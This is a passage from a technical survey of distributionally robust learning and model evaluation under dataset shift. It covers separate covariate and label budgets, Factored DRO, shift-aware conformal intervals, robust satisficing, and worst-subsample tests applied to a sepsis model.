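$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = D(Q_X \,\|\, P_X) + \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q_X}\big[D(Q_{Y \mid X} \,\|\, P_{Y \mid X})\big].$$

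The second term averages over the deployment covariates, so a change in outcomes counts for little among records that are rare in deployment.

A joint set limits only the sum of the two parts' divergences, so its worst case can use the whole radius on either part. The earlier classifier is wrong for 25% of group a, which is 80% of the population, and for 40% of group b. Suppose the developer fears that group b will grow from 20% to 40% of the population. That change has a KL divergence of 0.105, so a joint set needs at least that radius to include it.

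| Use of a budget of 0.105 | Share of group b | Error in group a | Error in group b | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% | 40% | 28% |
| Covariates only | 40% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| Labels only | 20% | 46% | 63% | 49.5% |
| Worst joint shift | 23% | 46% | 63% | 49.7% |

The worst joint shift uses 98% of the budget on the labels, so group b barely grows, even though its growth was the reason for the budget.

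With separate budgets, the developer could allow 0.105 for the covariates and 0.01 for the labels in each group. In the worst case, group b's share is then 40%, the two groups have error rates of 31% and 47%, and the overall error is 37.6%. A joint set large enough to contain all these distributions needs a radius of 0.115, and its worst-case error is 51%.

### Factored DRO

*Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues, 2022) uses separate KL budgets for contextual bandits. In these problems, a policy observes covariates (the context), chooses an action and receives a reward. The training data show rewards only for the actions that an earlier policy chose. In one example, the context is a voter's characteristics, the action is a type of letter, and the reward is whether the person votes.

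Write $\rho_X$ for the covariate budget and $\rho_Y$ for the budget on rewards given the context and action. The method has three steps:

1. For each context and action, find the lowest mean reward within $\rho_Y$ of the observed reward distribution.
2. For a given policy, average these values over its actions in each context, and find the lowest overall average within $\rho_X$ of the observed context distribution.
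3. Adjust the policy to raise that lowest average.

The first two steps use the same dual formula. For a reward $R$ and a budget $\rho$, the lowest mean is

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \Big\{ -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\rho \Big\},$$

so each step needs only a search over one number. The results of the first step don't depend on the policy, so one computation is enough. With a finite list of contexts, the error of the estimated worst case shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. With continuous contexts, each may occur only once, and Mu and colleagues approximate the exponential average from regressions that predict the first few powers of the reward.

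They tested Factored DRO on a simulation, on an image-classification problem recast as a bandit, and on a voting experiment in which a policy learned from one city was used in others. Factored DRO did better than ordinary policy learning and joint DRO on the shifted populations in all three. Rewards in the main tests were binary, and joint DRO mostly returned the ordinary policy, much as the theorem by Hu and colleagues would suggest for 0–1 losses. When the simulated population hardly changed, Factored DRO did slightly worse than the ordinary policy.

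However, these tests mostly involved covariate shift, as Mu and colleagues expected, so they set $\rho_Y$ to only 0.001. That budget lets a 50% chance of success fall only to 47.8%, which made the method close to marginal DRO. In a separate test with only reward shift, the factored and joint methods both did well. The experiments support a tight limit on the labels when mainly the covariates move, but they provide little evidence about using two large budgets together.

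*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) later applied a factored KL method and a method based on Wasserstein distance to stroke treatment. Both methods learned policies with lower costs than random treatment, a weak baseline, under all three uncertainty sets tested.

### Prediction intervals when the new covariates are available

With unlabelled cases from the deployment site, a developer can estimate the covariate shift and needs a budget only for the labels. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, use this to build prediction intervals. They start from conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out cases and makes the interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of them, such as 90%. Their method works as follows:

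1. Split the training data in half and fit the model on one half.
2. Compute the absolute error $|y - h(x)|$ for each case in the other half.
3. Train a classifier to tell training cases from deployment cases by their covariates, and use its odds as estimates of the covariate likelihood ratio $w(x)$.
4. Raise the target coverage from 90% to a higher level that allows for the worst label shift.
5. Find the weighted quantile of the errors at that level, and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction.

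For the fourth step, suppose an interval would cover a share $\beta$ of outcomes if only the covariates shifted. If the label distribution at each $x$ may also move by a KL divergence of up to $\rho_Y$, coverage can fall to

$$g(\beta) = \min\Big\{ z : z\log\frac{z}{\beta} + (1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\beta} \le \rho_Y \Big\}.$$

The formula has only two terms because an outcome is either inside the interval or outside it. For 90% coverage, the level rises to 93.7% when $\rho_Y = 0.01$ and to 96.4% when $\rho_Y = 0.04$.

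If the weights are exact, the interval covers at least 90% of deployment outcomes under every label shift within the budget. This coverage is an average over all deployment cases and may be lower for some kinds of patient. Errors in the weights reduce the guarantee. At $\rho_Y = 0.01$, an average error of 0.1 in weights that average 1 lowers it by about 6 points, to 84%. For problems with many covariates, where the weights are hard to estimate, Ai and Ren offer a second version that also models the distribution of the prediction errors at each $x$. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in the modelled distribution, plus sampling error.

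They compared the method with the joint robust conformal prediction of Cauchois and co-authors (2023). By the chain rule, the joint method needs a radius of $\rho_Y$ plus the divergence of the covariates. In their simulation, the means of two of the 50 covariates moved in deployment. The widths below are for a model that predicts the mean perfectly, with standard normal noise, $\rho_Y = 0.01$ and a target of 90%.

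| Shift in each mean | Covariate divergence | Width, Ai and Ren | Level for the joint method | Width, joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 94.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 99.7% | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.7 | 99.994% | 8.0 |

An interval with no allowance for shift would be 3.3 wide. In practice the joint method does worse than the table suggests, because conformal prediction treats the new case's error as unlimited. With the simulation's 1,000 held-out cases, any level above 99.9% therefore gives an infinitely wide interval. Ai and Ren report that the joint method often produced such intervals, while their own method had nearly exact coverage at the true $\rho_Y$.

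The pattern was the same in three applications with a coverage target of 80%: students' outcomes under a teaching programme, incomes in South Dakota predicted from New York data, and people's willingness to share COVID-19 headlines. Ordinary conformal prediction and reweighting alone both covered too few outcomes, and the joint method covered too many. The new method came close to the target over a wide range of $\rho_Y$. Part of its advantage comes from using the deployment covariates to reweight the errors, whereas the joint method used them only to set its radius.

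Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, use similar weights to make decisions when costs are uncertain. They assume either covariate shift or label shift and don't allow for other changes. If the weights are exact and lie between 0.1 and 10, and there are 1,000 held-out cases, their theorem guarantees coverage within about 10 percentage points of the target.

In a follow-up, *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim for the right coverage at each value of the covariates. They learn an invertible map from the deployment distribution to the calibration distribution, build the interval for the mapped case, and then map it back. They report better conditional coverage on nine data sets. Their method has no separate budgets, and its coverage guarantee assumes that the map is exact. Their general bound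 on the coverage error also contains a constant that remains even when there is no shift. For absolute errors with standard normal noise, this constant is about 32 percentage points, so the bound is of little use for small shifts.

### What the numbers mean

A limit is easier to choose when it is expressed as changes that a domain expert can judge. For example, allowing the risk to rise from 20% to 30% requires $\Gamma = 1.5$ or $\rho_Y = 0.028$.

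The two limits differ for rare outcomes. A rise from 2% to 3% also needs $\Gamma = 1.5$, but its KL divergence is only 0.002. A developer who sets $\rho_Y = 0.028$ for patients with a 20% risk therefore lets a 2% risk rise to about 6%. If relative changes are likely to be similar across patients, $\Gamma$ is the more natural limit.

For the covariates, if the share of patients over 65 may double, $\alpha$ must be at most 0.5.

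### Shifts between past sites or years

Labelled data from several hospitals or years show how large past shifts were. For each pair of hospitals or years, the developer can estimate the covariate likelihood ratio with a site classifier, and the ratio of outcome probabilities for similar patients. The developer can then use a high percentile of the covariate ratios as a guide to $1/\alpha$ and a high percentile of the outcome ratios as a guide to $\Gamma$. Mu and colleagues also recommend taking radii from similar data sets.

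Sampling noise inflates the largest observed ratio, so using it would exaggerate the shift. Suppose the developer compares 20 types of patient at two hospitals, with 100 cases of each type per hospital, and every type has a 10% risk at both. The largest of the 20 estimated ratios will typically be about 2.5, although the true $\Gamma$ is 1. Larger groups, or a smooth model of the change in risk, reduce this bias.

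The number of past sites limits how strong a guarantee one can give. If the next hospital and ten past ones are all random draws from the same population, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the next one's shift from the training hospital will be the largest of the eleven. Ten sites therefore cannot support a 99% guarantee without further assumptions.

A small labelled sample from the new site gives more direct evidence. Ai and Ren suggest using one to estimate an upper limit on $\rho_Y$, and prove that their guarantee holds if the estimate is independent of the other data and at least as large as the true shift. If the estimate is 0.01 but the true value is 0.04, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 86%, before allowing for errors in the weights.

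### Hiding a recorded covariate

When the main worry is an unrecorded factor, a developer can remove a recorded one and measure the conditional shift that results. The steps are:

1. Remove one covariate, such as smoking, from the data of two sites.
2. Estimate the risk given the remaining covariates at each site.
3. Find the $\Gamma$ or $\rho_Y$ that covers the difference.
4. Repeat with other covariates, and compare each result with the shift that remains when no covariate is hidden.

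In the earlier example with condition $C$, this procedure would give $\Gamma = 1.67$. With only one site, the developer can still work out the extremes. If every patient had the condition, the risk would rise from 30% to 60%, and if none had it, the risk would fall to 20%. So $\Gamma = 2$ covers any change in the frequency of $C$.

The result is only a benchmark, useful to a developer who can argue that no missing factor is as strong, or varies as much between sites, as smoking. Hospitals tend to record the factors they consider important, which supports that argument, but a factor may be missing because nobody has recognised it. The hidden covariate may also be correlated with the remaining ones, which would make the measured shift smaller than that of a factor unrelated to the recorded covariates. Ai and Ren hid two covariates in the data on students to create a conditional shift for their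 test, but did not use the result to choose $\rho_Y$.

### Predicting conditional shift from covariate shift

Even without labels from the new site, the covariates may indicate how large the conditional shift is. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology and social-science experiments. For each hypothesis, they compared all pairs of sites, treating one as the source and the other as the target. The covariates were demographic, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

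Adjusting for the covariates did not explain the differences between sites. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the target estimates contained fewer, with or without adjustment for covariate shift, and the adjustment sometimes lowered coverage further. Jin and colleagues also cite Lu and co-authors (2023), who found that covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites in welfare-to-work experiments.

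The size of the covariate shift was still informative. To measure it, they divide the change in each covariate's mean by that covariate's standard deviation, and take the root mean square over all $d$ covariates:

$$T_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(\mathbb{E}_Q[X_j] - \mathbb{E}_P[X_j])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_j)}}.$$

When the quantity of interest is the mean outcome, the conditional shift is

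$$T_{Y \mid X} = \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[Y - m_P(X)]\big|}{\mathrm{sd}_P(Y - m_P(X))},$$

where $m_P(x)$ is the mean outcome at $x$ in the source. For a treatment effect, they replace $Y$ by a quantity whose average is the effect. The conditional measure was usually no larger than the covariate measure, and both tended to be larger between US and non-US sites than within the United States. Without the standardisation, the pattern disappeared or the resulting intervals became much wider.

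They suggest two rules. The simpler one assumes $T_{Y \mid X} \le T_X$. The other treats the signed ratio of $T_{Y \mid X}$ to $T_X$ as normally distributed with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.75. Under that distribution, the simpler rule would hold for about 82% of pairs, and a 95% limit on $T_{Y \mid X}$ would be $1.47\,T_X$. Intervals based on the predicted shift kept valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

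Suppose three covariates have shifted by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Then $T_X = 0.22$. If 20% of patients have the outcome and the covariates predict it only weakly, the outcome's standard deviation given the covariates is about 0.4. The simpler rule then allows the risk to rise by nearly 9 percentage points, to 29%. A rise of that size in every patient group corresponds to $\Gamma \approx 1.4$. But the rule limits only the average change, so the risk in one group could rise by more while it falls in another.

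Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent influences raise or lower the frequency of different kinds of people. These influences shift recorded and unrecorded factors by similar amounts. But because the experimenters fix the chance of treatment, the variation from treatment assignment does not shift, which makes the standardised conditional shift smaller.

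An ordinary prediction problem has no randomised treatment, so this reason for a smaller conditional shift does not apply. If recorded and unrecorded factors together determine the outcome, the two measures have about the same typical size under the same model. With many unrelated covariates, the conditional measure would exceed the covariate measure about a third of the time, and its 95% limit would be nearer $2\,T_X$.

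The laboratories also tried to keep their experiments alike, and Jin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such settings. Their model does not fit a deliberate change, such as recruiting middle-aged people instead of students. The promotion that Duan and colleagues describe, which reversed the relation between discounts and customer loss, is probably another exception. One can use the covariates to choose a starting value for the label budget, but a known change in policy or measurement needs its own estimate.

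### Reporting results over a range

If the evidence doesn't determine the budget, the developer can train at several values and see where the preferred model changes. For example, a classifier that is wrong for 30% of both groups has a lower worst-case error under covariate shift than the one with error rates of 25% and 40% once group b can exceed a third of the population. That threshold corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.049. The developer then only has to decide whether a shift that large is plausible.

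The worst-case distribution helps in choosing the size of the budget. With a KL budget, its weights have a simple exponential form, so Mu and colleagues suggest examining it and judging whether it could occur. An expert who thinks a population with 40% in group b could not occur has a reason to reduce the budget. Duan and colleagues advise developers to report the average result as well as the worst case, which shows how much each increase in protection lowers average performance.

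### Fixing the tolerated loss

Robust satisficing, introduced by Long and co-authors in 2023, replaces the radius with a tolerated loss $\tau$. The method looks for the model with the smallest $k \ge 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h(X),Y)] \le \tau + k\,d(Q, P) \quad\text{for every } Q,$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions and the training sample stands in for $P$. The constant $k$, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss can rise above $\tau$ as the deployment distribution moves away. A higher $\tau$ allows a lower $k$.

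In the two-classifier example, suppose only the group shares shift, and let $d$ be the change in group b's share. The classifier that favours group a has an average error of 28%, which rises by 0.15 points for each point of shift. The other's error is 30% whatever the shares. With $\tau = 29\%$, only the first classifier meets the target when nothing shifts, so the method selects it. With $\tau = 30\%$, the second meets the target at any shift, so $k = 0$ and the method selects it instead. DRO switches to the second classifier when the allowed shift exceeds about 13 points. Many teams may find it easier to state an acceptable average error than a maximum shift.

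Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare upper bounds on how far each trained model's deployment loss exceeds the best achievable loss there. They use the Wasserstein distance. Let $D$ be the distance between training and deployment, and $L$ a limit on how steeply the loss can change. The part of each bound that depends on the shift is then

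| Method | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|
| ERM | $L D$ |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L \max(D - r,\, 0)$, if the shift is in a direction that the set covers fully |
| Robust satisficing | $k D$, with $k$ below $L$ |

Each robust method also has a penalty that grows with $r$ or $\tau$. If we ignore these penalties and set $L = 1$, $r = 0.6$ and $k = 0.5$, the shift term at a distance of 1 is 0.4 for DRO and 0.5 for robust satisficing. At a distance of 2, it is 1.4 for DRO and 1.0 for robust satisficing. DRO removes the effect of a shift inside its set but gives no extra protection against the part beyond it, whereas robust satisficing reduces the effect at every distance.

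This fits the comparison by Li and colleagues, whose bounds favour DRO if the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better if the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. They tested both methods on an inventory problem in which demand was expected to rise. Robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO when early orders were cheap and the expected rise was far too small. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO had lower costs when the expected rise was too large.

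Upper bounds can differ even when the trained models are the same. Li and colleagues cite a result by Wang and co-authors (2025) that, for certain convex problems, one can choose $r$ and $\tau$ so that the two methods give the same solution. Robust satisficing still requires choosing which part may shift. If it uses a distance between joint distributions, it protects against changes in covariates and labels together, as joint DRO does.

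### Signs of a bad choice

A label budget that is too large pulls predictions towards a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome with squared error, the robust prediction is 50% whenever the allowed range of risks includes 50%. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, every patient with an estimated risk between 33% and 67% gets this prediction, and at $\Gamma = 2.5$, so does everyone between 20% and 80%. A developer can plot the spread of predictions at each $\Gamma$ and stop increasing it before patients whom doctors would treat differently get the same score. For prediction intervals and sets, the signs that the budget is too large are infinite widths and sets that contain every possible label.

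Average accuracy on held-out training data often drops earlier. Protection requires some loss of accuracy, so it helps to set a maximum before training. But no loss can also be a bad sign. If the robust model makes the same predictions as ERM, the budget may be too small to matter, or the uncertainty set may have the problem that made joint DRO return the ordinary policy in the bandit tests.

If the error measured on labels from the next site exceeds the calculated worst case by more than sampling noise, the set was too small to contain the shift. For a 90% prediction interval, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 2 points with 200 labelled cases, so coverage of 84% would be strong evidence of a failure. The developer can then split the rise in loss into its covariate and label parts, as in the comparison of West Virginia and Maryland, and enlarge the budget for the part that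 moved. An error below the calculated worst case is weaker evidence that the set contained the shift, because the model may also do well on a distribution outside the set.

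## Testing a finished model against a chosen shift

A regulator or hospital may have to judge a model that someone else trained. The reviewer may have only one evaluation data set and no data from the sites that will use the model. They can still estimate how badly the model would do if a chosen part of the distribution shifted. This is easier than robust training because the model is fixed, so its loss on every evaluation case is already known.

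### The worst subsample

As before, Subbaswamy and colleagues look for the worst subsample of share $\alpha$ that one can select using the shifting variables $W$ and the fixed variables $Z$ without changing the distribution of $Z$.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simple example in which half of all patients are sick, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A classifier uses whether a patient was tested and, if so, the result. It classifies every untested patient as healthy. Among tested patients, it misclassifies 7% of the sick and 69% of the healthy. Its overall accuracy is 75%.

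To examine a change in ordering habits, let $W$ be the test order and $Z$ the disease status. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst subsample consists of half of the sick patients, chosen from the untested first, and half of the healthy ones, chosen from the tested first. The model is wrong for 57% of these sick patients and 37% of these healthy ones, so accuracy falls to 53%. If disease status could also shift, the worst half would be 73% sick, and accuracy would be 51%.

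With $\mu(W,Z)$ as the expected loss given $W$ and $Z$, the dual formula for the worst-case loss is

$$R_\alpha = \min_{\eta(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(Z) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mu(W,Z) - \eta(Z)\big)_+\Big].$$

Among cases with the same $Z$, the best threshold $\eta(Z)$ separates the worst share $\alpha$ of expected losses from the rest. In the example, it is 0.07 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. When $Z$ has many values, quantile regression can estimate the threshold as a function of $Z$.

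### The estimator and its correction term

The algorithm uses cross-fitting, which means that it never predicts a case's loss from a model fitted to that case:

1. Split the evaluation data into $K$ folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to fit a model $\hat\mu$ of the expected loss and then a model $\hat\eta$ of its threshold.
3. Apply both models to the fold, and set $\hat h_i = 1$ for each case whose predicted loss exceeds its threshold and $\hat h_i = 0$ for the rest.
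4. Average the following quantity over all $N$ cases, where $\ell_i$ is the observed loss:

$$\hat\eta_i + \frac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu_i - \hat\eta_i)_+ + \frac{1}{\alpha}\hat h_i\,(\ell_i - \hat\mu_i).$$

The last term is the correction. For a selected case, the two appearances of $\hat\mu_i$ cancel, and the whole expression reduces to

$$\hat\eta_i + \frac{1}{\alpha}\hat h_i\,(\ell_i - \hat\eta_i).$$

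We use the loss model and the threshold to select the worst subsample, then estimate its loss from the observed losses. If the loss model predicts a 10% error rate for cases with a true error rate of 15%, the estimate still uses 15%.

Some cases are still selected wrongly, but these are mostly likely to be cases close to the threshold, and swapping them for one another hardly changes the average. The resulting error is at most on the order of the share of misplaced cases times the error in their predicted losses, both of which are small. A small error in the threshold also cancels, because the threshold is added once in the first term and then subtracted, with weight $1/\alpha$, for a share $\alpha$ of cases.

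The worst-case estimate can therefore converge faster than the flexible machine-learning models it relies on. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that if the models' errors shrink slightly faster than $N^{-1/3}$, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$. At these rates, eight times as much data roughly halves the models' errors and cuts the estimate's error by almost two thirds.

A 95% confidence interval is $\hat R_\alpha \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in step 4. The interval assumes that few cases have expected losses exactly at the threshold. This assumption fails when $W$ is a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a test was ordered, because all untested patients with the same $Z$ then have the same expected loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues break these ties by adding a random number between 0 and $\epsilon$ to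 each predicted loss, which changes the worst case by at most $\epsilon$.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, argue that the proof is incorrect and that the estimator needs a further correction for errors in the threshold. The proof does cite a theorem about optimisation problems that doesn't fit the formula. But the slope of the expected estimate with respect to the threshold is $1 - \Pr(\mu > \eta \mid Z)/\alpha$, which is zero at the true threshold, so small errors there have no first-order effect and the proof's conclusion appears to be right. Li and colleagues avoid the question in their own version by choosing a new threshold on each evaluation fold.

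### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a sepsis model from Hospital A. The data cover 278,947 emergency-department encounters over four years, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and used the rest to train a random forest on vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex and indicators of which tests doctors had ordered. For the worst-case analysis, they let test ordering shift but held the joint distribution of disease status, age and sex fixed. The loss was 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one.

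They then compared the estimate with the model's accuracy at Hospital B, which is in the same network. Doctors ordered a lactate test for 11% of patients at A and 23% at B, but they ordered the other laboratory test, a white blood cell count, about equally often at both. The patients' ages were very similar, and 42% of patients at A and 39% at B were women.

At a share of 0.39, the worst subsample had an ordering rate of 23%, the same as Hospital B's. The model was less accurate at B than at A, and its accuracy at B was roughly equal to the estimate for that subsample, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

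This result supports the method for one real change in test ordering. But a worst case is only a lower limit on accuracy, so much better accuracy at B would have been equally consistent with the theory. The close match may mean that doctors at B ordered extra tests for patients the model diagnosed badly, or it may be a coincidence.

Matching the overall ordering rate doesn't guarantee that B lies within the limit either. A share of 0.39 allows the ordering rate for any kind of patient to rise by a factor of up to 2.6. The overall rate rose by a factor of 2.1, but a rise from 5% to 20% in one group, a factor of 4, would exceed that limit. The method also holds prevalence fixed, but prevalence was 2.1% at A and 2.8% at B. A model that never predicted sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at A and 97.2% at B, so part of any drop in accuracy could have come from the difference in prevalence.

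Finally, the comparison used B's ordering rate to choose the share, and a reviewer without data from B would have to guess the share. Comparing one pair of similar hospitals also cannot show how often the limit would hold elsewhere, or whether the method works as well for changes in the patient population.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the model with a second random forest, trained with the surgery estimator to withstand changes in test ordering. They measured each model on its own worst subsample. The second model's advantage grew as the subsample shrank, and was statistically significant at shares of 0.1 and below.

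The ordinary model was also compared with qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The model was significantly more accurate at every share, even though the comparison used the model's own worst subsamples, which favoured qSOFA. But accuracy is a weak measure at 2.1% prevalence, because false alarms lower it and catching sepsis raises it only slightly. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which of the two would miss fewer patients with sepsis.

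The subsamples show where the ordinary model is vulnerable. As they got smaller, the correlation between sepsis and having a test ordered fell. The model would therefore do worse in a hospital that tests widely than in one that tests selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate lowered its accuracy only slightly. A regulator could describe this weakness in a warning label.

### Shifting one mechanism by a parameter

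A share such as 0.39 doesn't tell a doctor what has changed. Thams and colleagues instead have the reviewer describe the shift by a few parameters. For a yes-or-no variable, they add a chosen function to its log-odds given $Z$. In the test-ordering example, the new ordering rate is

$$P_\delta(W=1 \mid Z) = \sigma\big(\theta(Z) + \delta_0 + \delta_1 Z\big),$$

where $\theta(Z)$ is the old log-odds, $Z$ is 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The parameter $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the sick. The same approach works for any conditional distribution in the exponential family, which includes every distribution over categories and the normal distribution. Several mechanisms can shift at once, each with its own parameters. The set of allowed values of $\delta$ is a parametric robustness set.

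Reweighting the evaluation data gives the loss at any particular $\delta$. Finding the worst $\delta$ this way is hard, because the loss can have many local peaks and large weights make it noisy. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function around $\delta = 0$. If one variable shifts by the same $\delta$ for everyone, the approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, W \mid Z)\big] + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell, (W - \mathbb{E}[W \mid Z])^2 \mid Z\big)\big].$$

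In the linear term, more testing raises the loss if the model does worse on tested patients than on untested patients with the same $Z$. Both covariances use the original data, without weights.

In the example, the formula gives an error of $25.2\% - 2.4\delta + 3.7\delta^2$, in percentage points. At $\delta = -1.05$, the overall testing rate falls from 50% to 30%. The formula gives an error of 31.8%, and the exact error is 31.2%. At $\delta = -4$, where hardly anyone gets a test, the formula gives 94%, but the exact error is 48%. So the approximation is useful only for moderate shifts.

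With several parameters, the linear coefficients form a vector $g$ and the second derivatives a matrix $H$. The worst shift of length at most $\lambda$ solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \lambda}\ g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

This problem can also have several local maxima, but its solution satisfies $(\nu I - H)\,\delta = g$ for some $\nu \ge 0$ that is at least as large as every eigenvalue of $H$. The search over all directions therefore normally reduces to a search over $\nu$, which standard solvers do quickly.

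How much the quadratic approximation helps depends on which variable shifts. Suppose the mean of a normal variable moves by $\delta$ standard deviations and the loss equals that variable. Thams and colleagues' formulas then give reweighting about 11 times the variance of the quadratic estimate at $\delta = 2$, and more than 850 times at $\delta = 3$. For a yes-or-no variable, they found that reweighting stayed accurate at large shifts but the quadratic estimate did not.

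### A test on generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested the search on face images generated from a causal model of attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, which let them measure the true loss. They trained a classifier that predicted gender from the images with 91.2% accuracy. They chose this task because it is a common test of bias, and did not endorse it. Using 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each, they searched for the worst change in eight attributes. The change was described by 31 parameters with a total length of at most 2.

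| Search method | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 seconds |
| Reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 seconds |

The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 searches. The reweighting search predicted the lowest accuracy but found milder shifts, probably because it selected values of $\delta$ at which the estimate was noisy. Reweighting was as accurate as the quadratic formula when used only to evaluate the shift that the quadratic method had found. A reviewer can therefore search with the quadratic method and check the result with reweighting.

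A typical worst shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%. This shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. With a limit of 8 instead of 2, the average drop in accuracy was 23%. The method covers only changes in the recorded attributes, and the test held fixed the distribution of images given those attributes.

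### Choosing between a share and a parameter

The test-ordering example shows how the two kinds of set differ. The figures below follow from the example's probabilities.

| Allowed shift | Sick tested | Healthy tested | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% | 75% |
| Subsample of 80% | 66% | 34% | 69% |
| Subsample of 50% | 46% | 54% | 53% |
| Subsample of 25% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Any $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ | 0% | 100% | 15% |
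| Any $\delta_0$, with $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| $\delta_0$ only, with testing down by at most 20 points | 49% | 11% | 69% |

In the worst subsample at any share below about 54%, doctors test the healthy more often than the sick, which no hospital would do. Thams and colleagues argue from this that a share that looks moderate can describe an implausible shift. They suggest showing the worst case to medical experts, tightening the limits if that case could not happen, and repeating. The last three rows of the table follow their own example of this process.

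However, each round of tightening removes shifts from the test, and experts may reject one that later occurs. A parametric set also leaves out changes that the reviewer didn't write into the function, such as extra testing of older patients only. The worst-subsample test includes such changes automatically if age is among the fixed variables. Thams and colleagues regard the methods as complementary. A reviewer could use subsamples to find which patients matter, then parameters to describe a realistic change in their care.

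### Subpopulations defined by chosen attributes

Sometimes the concern is a group of people whom the model serves badly, rather than a mechanism such as test ordering. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* points out that such groups are especially hard to detect if nobody has defined them in advance. Li and colleagues let the reviewer name attributes, such as age and race, without dividing them into groups. Their method solves the worst-subsample problem with the attributes as $W$ and no fixed variables.

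If it is hard to choose $\alpha$, the reviewer can set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest share $\alpha^*$ at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. A small $\alpha^*$ is good because even small subpopulations then have acceptable losses. For the earlier classifier, which is wrong for 25% of group a and 40% of group b (a fifth of the population), a maximum error of 32.5% gives an $\alpha^*$ of 0.4.

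Li and colleagues first used the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin for 4,788 patients. Errors differed much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. The smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data, which suggests $\alpha = 0.05$ is a natural choice. When all the covariates could define the subpopulation, linear regression did about as well as random forests and boosted trees, even at $\alpha = 0.05$. That supports using linear regression, the simplest model, but the loss of all the models on the worst 5% was up to six times their average.

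In a second study, they compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images. The evaluation images were from before 2014, and the test images were from 2016 to 2018. One classifier was built on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Two were DenseNet networks, one trained with ERM and the other with IRM, and the fourth was a DPN-68 network.

| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, later images | Loss in Africa, later images |
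|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The IRM model had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but CLIP was substantially better on the worst subpopulations by location, cloud cover and other recorded data. CLIP also had the lowest losses on the later images. Choosing by average loss would have raised the loss on those images only slightly overall, since the IRM model came a close second, but much more in Africa. The evidence is limited to four models, and Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had already found it unusually robust.

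### Limits of a single data set

All these methods reweight the reviewer's existing cases or extrapolate from them. If a new hospital uses a test that doesn't appear in the evaluation data, the reviewer can't find out how the model would respond to it by choosing a small share or a large $\delta$.

The correction term doesn't protect against a wrong choice of what to hold fixed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* tests a similarly corrected estimator of a model's performance in a new population, breaking one assumption at a time. The estimator stayed accurate when some regions of the data lacked labels. Its bias grew when the outcome given the covariates also shifted, and when an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and whether the outcome was recorded.

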